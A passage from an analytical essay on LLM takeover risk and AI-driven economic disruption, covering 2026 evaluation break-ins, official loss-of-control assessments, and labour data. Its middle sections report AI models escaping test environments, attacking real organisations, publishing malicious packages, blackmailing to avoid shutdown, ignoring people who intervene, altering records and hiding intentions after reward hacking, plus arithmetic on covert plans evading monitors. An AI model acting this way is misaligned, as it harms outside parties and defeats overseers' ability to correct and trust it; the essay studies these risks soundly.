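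The size of the improvement is harder to measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so that test can't show further progress.

Getting into a system is also easier than keeping access to it, because defenders can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore backups. No incident so far shows a model keeping access to a network while capable people worked to remove it.

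#### Research and ordinary work

The clearest evidence that models are getting better at research comes from mathematics. Models have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which shows they can do more than help human researchers with the easy parts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test.

Baum, however, had in mind new military or surveillance technology. Mathematics needs no laboratory, but somebody developing a weapon has to choose what to build, obtain materials, run experiments and find out why the prototype failed. A model might help with the theory but would still need people or very capable robots for the rest.

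Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in a system that had to correct its own plans.

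A model can be profitable without meeting one employer's demanding standard, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. But a system that can't reliably tell which of its findings matter would have trouble running a company, let alone an economy.

### Which reassurances remain

Several of Baum's reasons for reassurance no longer hold. Models no longer fail at basic planning, and people no longer have to direct each step of an attack. AI now contributes enough to AI research to affect its pace. Baum also cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, which might have slowed progress. As of December 2026, progress has apparently sped up. Baum had allowed that it might not slow, since developers can also train models on data that other models generate.

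His argument about money has weakened too. He thought investors might refuse to pay for ever larger models because the companies were making heavy losses. Newsroom America reported in November that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public was a "blockbuster". The proceeds can pay for a lot of computing power, though the sale doesn't prove that the business will be profitable. A model that earns billions for Anthropic still can't spend them on a takeover unless it also gains control of the company's accounts.

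Other reasons for reassurance still hold. Models still have weak judgement, and nobody has shown one combining all six abilities over months in the real world. Baum's broader suspicion that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, has fundamental limits may still be right, though any limits are evidently further away than they looked in 2024.

His advice depended on these findings. He thought governments didn't need drastic measures against takeover "unless and until" warning signs emerged, and he proposed that they watch for increases in the abilities on his list. Such signs might justify halting research until the danger was resolved. By his test, some of them have now appeared. On self-improvement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's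 early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Power, chips and factories

Baum's list covers what a system can do but not what it needs to keep running. He discusses computing power, but as a limit on building larger models. He notes that much of the world's chip manufacturing is in Taiwan and that new computing facilities are difficult to build. Such limits would also matter to a system trying to manage without people.

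A model runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need constant electricity and cooling. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would still work after seven years. The power would probably fail much sooner, because power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews, and somebody has to repair the lines that storms bring down. Making new chips would require mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated machines ever built. A language model can explain how to do many of these jobs, but it would need people or robots to do the physical work.

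This makes rapid extinction hard to believe with today's technology, and RAND's researchers reached the same conclusion because an AI system would have to keep running without humans. It is weaker evidence that people would stay in control. Dictators pay or threaten engineers to run their power stations, and an AI system that controlled enough money, information or weapons might do the same. The engineers could defeat it by walking out, but only if they knew what was happening, agreed to act together and could bear the consequences.

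Baum also describes a gradual takeover, which resembles the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The models would still need people to maintain the machines, but people would come to depend on the models too, so turning them off would no longer be an easy choice.

### Opponents

A takeover would also have to succeed against people trying to prevent it. Most tests leave this out. In a physics test, for example, nobody tries to stop the model from solving the problems.

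The closest thing to a test against opponents in Baum's paper is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. In 2022, researchers at Meta combined a language model with planning software and reached a human level of play. That was impressive evidence that an AI system can combine strategy and persuasion, but Diplomacy has fixed rules, and human players who are losing can't shut the system down.

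Secrecy becomes harder as a plan gets longer. If a system had to take 200 covert actions and each had a 1% chance of alerting someone, it would get through all of them unnoticed about 13% of the time. Halving the risk per action would raise that to about 37%. Small improvements in concealment or monitoring can therefore greatly change the chance that a long plan stays secret.

Many copies of a model could also keep trying. If a thousand independent attempts each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 63%. But the attempts aren't independent, because people learn from the failures, as OpenAI did when it replaced its faulty shutdown system. Defenders can also use capable models. The danger is greatest if an attempt succeeds before defenders have seen enough failures to know what to look for.

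### The official judgement on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems showed early signs of relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This would require sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gives the systems the opportunity. As Veiga notes, the report called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

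The report's list of abilities overlaps with Baum's but focuses more on evading monitors and surviving shutdown attempts. In one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own parameters. But models couldn't reliably complete important steps towards copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computers.

The report appeared in February, when some of its evidence was already old. Its chart of self-copying skills covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were by then far behind the best models. It also said that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months. METR's newer figures make that part of its reassurance out of date. The point about combining several abilities over a long period without people noticing has held up better.

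A newer brief comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that the attack on Hugging Face combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio co-chairs the panel and also led the Safety Report, so the brief is not an entirely independent second opinion. A few days earlier he had gone further, telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

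The brief doesn't overturn the February judgement, partly because it defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's run of 20 September might briefly have met that definition, since it continued for two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed. It fell far short of the Safety Report's definition because someone then stopped it by hand. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It warns that this uncertainty is not evidence that people will stay in control, and that stopping one incident doesn't show they could stop a more capable system.

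The agents were able to break into another company's systems, whether the fault lay in their training or in OpenAI's precautions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Better containment might well have prevented the attack, and the panel itself says that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But this objection concerns who was responsible and how to prevent another attack, not what the agents were able to do.

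METR's November review, the most recent of these assessments, still rates the catastrophic risk from automated research as low, but it covers only the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. If Anthropic really is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, they improved as much between then and December as they would have in about ten months at the old rate.

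## Whether current models act against their makers' intentions

Greater ability makes a model more dangerous only if somebody misuses it or if it does things its makers and users did not want. Researchers have found three distinct kinds of unwanted behaviour. Models sometimes write hostile text, such as a promise of revenge on humanity. They sometimes break rules to finish a task that a person gave them. In a few laboratory tests, they have seemed to pursue aims of their own.

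MIRI and Carlsmith's takeover argument requires a system with a lasting goal, because the system has to behave well during testing and seek power later. An agent that breaks rules only to finish its current task has no such goal. It could still cause a disaster if it were capable enough to do irreversible damage before the task ended, which is closer to what Amodei fears from a botnet. Hostile text leads to neither takeover nor disaster unless software or a person acts on it.

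### Hostile text

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?*, tested ten models by writing the beginning of a reply and having each model continue it. In a typical opening, an AI assistant discovers that humans have deliberately limited its mind, grows furious, and announces that it will now list its actions. The researchers wrote 70 of these openings by hand, on themes such as revenge, betrayal and seizing power. They then used other models to produce variations and kept 2,138 openings in all, half in Chinese and half in English.

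A language model then scored each continuation on two scales, following examples that people had marked. One scale measured hostility towards humans, and the other measured threat, meaning how far the text described workable actions that could do severe harm. Even when instructed to be a faithful assistant, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 66% for hostility and 40% for threat on the English openings. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 22% and 5%. The researchers also offered the models imaginary tools, half for protecting humans and half for destroying them, and the models often chose the destructive ones.

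This is weak evidence about how models would behave, because the opening already contains an angry character, a grievance and a decision to act. Language models are first trained to continue a text in the direction it is already going, and a novelist given the same opening would probably write something similar. Cui and colleagues found that the threatening words depended strongly on the parts of the opening about humans restricting the AI, and concluded that models tend to retaliate against mistreatment. A simpler explanation is that the models were following the pattern of stories about mistreated machines, which usually end in retaliation.

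The study's comparison can't rule out that the hostility came from the story the models were given. On prompts from an older safety test, no model averaged above 10% on either scale when told to be faithful. But those prompts are requests for help with things like crime and don't portray an AI that resents people, so low resentment scores are to be expected. Giving the models the same openings with a different narrator, such as a mistreated servant, would have been more informative. If they wrote the servant's revenge just as readily, the hostility would be coming from the story.

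The result shows that telling a model to be loyal may not stop it from continuing a hostile text. That text could have real consequences if software executed it as commands. But somebody would first have to write the hostile opening, so this is closer to misuse than to a model turning against its makers.

### The incidents of 2026

The break-ins that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 are better evidence, because the models acted on real computers and nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test when they broke out of an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar break-ins.

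Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

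The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for software in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and through one of them Claude reached further systems at a security company.
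- An internal research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In early August, Meta reported that one of its models had found ways around another company's security, according to Veiga. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time.

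Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and in September disclosed a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broken into outside systems.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were milder. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

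These cases are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the British tests found nine in 43, or about one in five. Much of the difference is probably due to opportunity, since a model that can solve an exercise in the intended way doesn't need to find another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* fits this explanation. A separate review of recent evaluations run inside the company's own containment software found no case in which a model had broken through to forbidden outside systems, but it did find models using gaps that people had left by mistake. A low rate over all tasks is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed.

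#### The missing safeguards

Some observers objected that people had switched off some of the safeguards. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters and monitoring that accompany its public models, to measure what the models could do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic similarly told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked this back, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

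Much of this objection is correct. Anthropic's models would not have reached those organisations if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The company also found that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three intrusions it reported in July. People who use Claude at work run a much smaller risk than the tests suggest.

However, Anthropic had left the models' safety training in place. This training is supposed to make a model behave well even without the external filters that were missing from the tests, but in several runs it was not enough. An open connection also does not explain what happened at OpenAI, where the models got out of the test environment on their own.

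#### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that claim, which had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, in September. Investigators had since rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

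Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and described the behaviour as reckless. The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed, because that model continued its attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

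In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is unclear how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

### Rule-breaking outside hacking tests

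Anthropic's investigation covers one company's models, and most of the work models do isn't hacking. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from several companies on a much wider range of risks. Nearly all were good at avoiding harmful content but did much worse on tasks where they acted on their own. Some carried on with a task and disregarded people who intervened, which the researchers call "goal fixation". The researchers suspect that safety training has taught models to avoid suspicious words more than to consider the consequences of their actions. They also found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version. Models can get worse as companies develop them if a company trains for one skill and neglects the rest, but they don't have to. Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5.

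An agent that ignores an order to stop resembles the power-seeking systems that instrumental convergence predicts, but in these tests the agent was still working on its assigned task. That difference may not matter to a person who wants to regain control during a dangerous task.

### Signs of a lasting aim

The best-known evidence that a model might have aims of its own comes from 2025 tests described in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of tasks at a simulated company. In one run, the model learned from internal emails that the company planned to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In some scenarios, it resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of runs. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

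This looks like self-preservation, but researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. The company says that training has removed the behaviour from newer models. If that account is right, the model was imitating familiar stories, much as Cui's models did, although nobody had written the first lines of a threat for it. It would have adopted the role because the situation resembled those stories, which could also happen outside a test.

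In later tests, Anthropic examined cases in which a model acted on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Models altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. These cases come closer to showing an independent aim than the July break-ins do, because nobody had given the models a task that required such behaviour. But the situations were constructed, and misconduct in one episode doesn't show that a model has an aim it would pursue for months.

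The most worrying experiment suggests that ordinary cheating could lead to worse behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. According to the headline, it hid dangerous intentions 70% of the time. The model was not a product, but companies do sometimes reward cheating by accident, so cheating might do more harm than just lowering the quality of a model's work.

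Evidence from real use and incidents is more reassuring. In its notes on the safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's outputs, and no deception that followed a long-term strategy. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. Some models tried to stop the task, whereas a system with its own ambitions would have had reason to keep quiet and retain its access.

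Failing to find a hidden aim doesn't prove there is none. If a model acted on such an aim in one task out of 10,000, a thousand tests would miss it about 90% of the time. A model that could recognise tests would be even harder to catch. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's.

Researchers can study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but the internal evidence so far is only suggestive. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's analysis weakly suggested that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Such evidence helps in deciding how far to trust a model's explanations, but it falls far short of a method for reading a model's aims and certifying that none is dangerous.

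### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't train a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world and correcting it if it tries. They have to train it in safe situations and hope it behaves equally well in dangerous ones. How far this training generalises to new situations may therefore matter more than the model's score on any particular test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why.

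By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Claims that training has eliminated a particular fault, such as blackmail, are therefore convincing only if the model also behaves well in situations unlike those in its training.

Anthropic found similarly mixed results when it investigated the break-ins. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had kept out of training. But the models that entered outside systems in July's cases had also had safety training, and it did not reliably carry over to a hacking exercise connected to the real internet. All these results came from checking the models afterwards. Nobody can yet reliably predict which lessons a model will apply in a new situation, such as a real chance to seize power.

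### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's official view of the danger has become slightly more pessimistic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month.

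Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with several claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere but has escaped detection. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in particular situations. If one of these claims turned out to be wrong, the others might still prevent a disaster.

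METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, giving less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

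The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work. A reviewer with more access might have found stronger evidence of alignment, or more problems.

Baum's equation multiplies the chance that a system could take over by the chance that it would if it could, so limited abilities are no longer reassuring once models become more capable. If current models have a 1% chance of being able to take over, and the unknown chance that an able model would do so is between 1% and 30%, the total risk is between 0.01% and 0.3%, which is low either way. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to take over, the same uncertainty about its aims puts the risk between 0.5% and 15%.

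Each new model therefore needs a fresh assessment of what it can do. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, for example, no longer show how much better the latest model is. The company's report also acknowledges that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes. When Anthropic can no longer cite its models' limited abilities as reassurance, it will have to rely on evidence that the models are aligned and that its safeguards work, which METR found to be the weakest parts of its case.

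## Whether economic disruption alone is an existential threat

Large language models could cause a catastrophe through economic disruption even if they are not misaligned, if employers find them cheaper than staff. But societies have already suffered and survived most of the kinds of harm that people expect from this disruption.

A recession reduces people's incomes but leaves the workforce, the factories and engineers' knowledge in place, so the means of recovery remain. Bostrom left even major global recessions out of his existential risks for this reason. Mass automation would leave more productive capacity than an ordinary recession does, because the machines that replaced the workers would still be producing.

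### Disasters that societies survived

Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by about a quarter, and by 1933 about a quarter of the workforce had no job. Share prices lost nearly nine-tenths of their value. Output returned to its 1929 level by 1936, though unemployment stayed high until the United States entered the Second World War. The death rate did not rise in the worst years of the Great Depression. Suicides increased, but deaths from most other causes fell.

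The collapse of the Soviet economy did far more harm to people's health. By official figures, Russia's output fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 1998. The figures probably exaggerate the loss, because Soviet factories had made many goods that nobody wanted. But life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 65 years in the late 1980s to under 58 in 1994, and estimates of premature adult deaths in the following decade range from 2.5 to 3 million. Output passed its 1990 level around 2007, and men's life expectancy recovered in the early 2010s.

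The Black Death was much worse than either. It killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, though some historians think it killed more. The population took roughly two centuries to recover, and longer in England. Yet courts, universities and long-distance trade carried on, and the survivors still knew how to farm, build and govern.

These cases are strong evidence that societies can recover from enormous losses, but weaker evidence about who would benefit from a recovery after mass automation. The plague made workers scarce, so the survivors could demand better pay. England's rulers tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, but real wages still rose over the following century. Mass automation by AI would weaken workers' bargaining power, because employers would need fewer of them.

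Russia and the United States recovered in economies where employers eventually needed people again. No past slump shows what happens to workers if employers never need them again. Russia could also sell oil and gas to countries that were not in crisis, which would be harder in a worldwide slump. But most countries recovered from the Great Depression, which was worldwide.

Lost income can also kill people when there is enough food for everyone. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, happened less because food was short than because labourers couldn't pay for it. Other scholars dispute how much food there was. If Sen was right, an automated economy could produce plenty of food while people who had lost their wages went hungry. That would be a terrible failure of government, but a later government could correct it.

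### The 2028 crisis scenario

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the best-known account of how AI might wreck an economy. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), also known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

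The crisis starts with companies behaving sensibly. As AI improves, a company lays off office workers and spends part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so businesses that sell to them lose revenue. To protect their profits, those businesses also lay off staff and buy AI. Citrini Research called this a loop "with no natural brake".

Office workers have an outsized effect on the loop because, in the memo, they hold half of all jobs but account for about three-quarters of spending on non-essentials. Many find other work at lower pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers.

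Then the trouble spreads to finance. Software companies can't repay loans from lenders who assumed customers would renew their subscriptions every year. Some of these lenders had invested households' savings through life insurers. House prices fall in cities with many technology workers, and banks begin to doubt mortgages that were sound when they made them. The federal government collects 12% less revenue than forecasters projected, just as more people need its help.

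The scenario alarmed investors. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's market fall may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But the imagined crisis is smaller than the historical ones.

| Disaster | Loss of output | Human cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe | Total output fell with the population | A third to a half of the population died | Population: about two centuries |
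| Great Depression in the United States | About a quarter | 25% unemployment | Output: 7 years from the start; low unemployment: 13 |
| Russia after 1990 | More than 40% | 2.5 to 3 million premature deaths | Output: about 17 years |
| Citrini Research's scenario for 2028 | A recession of unstated depth | 10.2% unemployment | Still under way when the memo ends |

American unemployment has been higher than 10.2% twice since the Second World War, reaching 10.8% in late 1982 and nearly 15% in April 2020. According to the memo, if the mortgage market broke too, shares might fall by 57%, as they did in the financial crisis that began in 2007. That would still be a smaller fall than in the Great Depression.

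A defender of the scenario could object that the table covers only part of the crisis. If nothing stops the loop, unemployment would keep climbing from 10.2% after June 2028. But Citrini Research itself thought an economy could find a new balance, and wrote that "repricing is not the same as collapse".

### Where the lost wages would go

Economists disputed the idea that AI could keep raising output while spending collapsed. The memo calls such output "Ghost GDP", because it appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for somebody. If computers in North Dakota do the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan, the wages those people lose become someone else's profits or savings. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) likewise argued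 that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising too.

The remaining disagreement is over whether those who receive workers' lost pay would spend or invest as much of it as the workers did. In an example from the memo, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lost, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. If the workers used to spend 90% of their pay, they would have spent $27 million of that $30 million. Total demand doesn't change if the new recipients also spend or invest 90%, but if they spend or invest only 60%, or $18 million, demand falls by $9 million and other businesses have to cut back.

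The accounting rule still holds in a recession, because output and income fall together. It therefore disproves Ghost GDP but doesn't rule out a recession, and the memo does describe falling output in 2027. Whether output falls depends on how quickly the money is spent again.

Albrecht thinks falling prices would do much to keep people employed. When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left for other things. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Citadel Securities adds that the price of computing would rise if every company tried to replace its staff at the same time. Companies would stop replacing people wherever computing cost more than wages. This limit would weaken if computing became cheaper faster than demand for it grew.

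Governments could also step in. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complained that the scenario has no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't tell why the crash happens. He saw two vaguely plausible ways for AI to cause one, but thought neither very likely and believed that governments would know how to respond. The American government spent enormous sums to support incomes during the pandemic. According to the memo, however, the pandemic was temporary, while workers replaced by AI might need support indefinitely.

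According to Citadel Securities, a lasting collapse in demand would require a sharp acceleration in AI adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. A severe recession could happen without all of these, as many have, but the list is a fair guide to how much would have to go wrong for a slump to continue indefinitely.

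#### Work that remains

The memo also assumes that people would run out of useful work because AI would be better at any new job. Albrecht answers with comparative advantage, which also came up in the takeover debate. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for the sick. AI could do an hour of a person's caring in six minutes, but it could use those six minutes to do ten person-hours of coding. A person who does the caring gives up only one hour of coding. So it makes sense to leave the caring to people, even though AI is better at it.

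This shows that people would have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If a hospital can buy an hour of care from a machine for $2, it has little reason to pay a nurse $30 for the same care. The nurse keeps her wage only while such machines are scarce or patients want a human nurse. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in some tasks, and sees this as the adjustment that keeps people employed.

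Output has risen before without doing much for workers. In the early Industrial Revolution, British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes this period as the "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who observed it. The pause ended, so it was not an existential catastrophe, but two generations of workers could have lived through it without seeing the gains that economists now cite as reassurance.

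The economists argue convincingly that there would be no endless slump, but they are much less reassuring about whether people would keep their influence. Citadel Securities concedes that if companies could replace nearly all human labour at stable cost, labour's share of income could collapse while profits soared. It argues that the economy would keep going because owners would spend or invest the profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence in this way without any crisis to warn them.

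### Jobs at the end of 2026

None of this is visible yet in the unemployment rate. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%, so average hourly pay bought less.

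Economists read the same figures in opposite ways. One whom Rainey quotes called the report "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Another called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck with little hiring and little firing. The memo's 2028 scenario doesn't help choose between these readings, because its unemployment rate is also still stable at the end of 2026.

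Layoffs that companies blame on AI are rising from a low level. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that employers gave AI as the reason for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times October's number, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month total is about one cut for every 1,100 American workers. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) notes that announced cuts of all kinds fell to 692,510 over the same months, down 41% from the year before.

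Building AI also employs people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. The new jobs outnumber the cuts, but a laid-off copywriter probably doesn't have the skills to do them. The construction jobs may also end when the buildings are finished.

Layoff counts can overstate or understate AI's effect on employment. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may stop hiring because of AI, which produces no announcement.

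#### Young workers

The best evidence of such a hiring slowdown comes from payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) grouped occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Software development and customer service are highly exposed. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

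Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If it had grown by 10% in both, the more exposed occupations would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Companies mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The decline was mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and the gap persisted when the researchers left out technology companies and accounted for interest rates and remote work.

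Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. They call the young workers "canaries in a coal mine", which makes them an early warning rather than a measure of the damage.

Studies from other countries don't agree on the cause. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard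 found a decline among young workers in Denmark similar to the American one, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers used AI.

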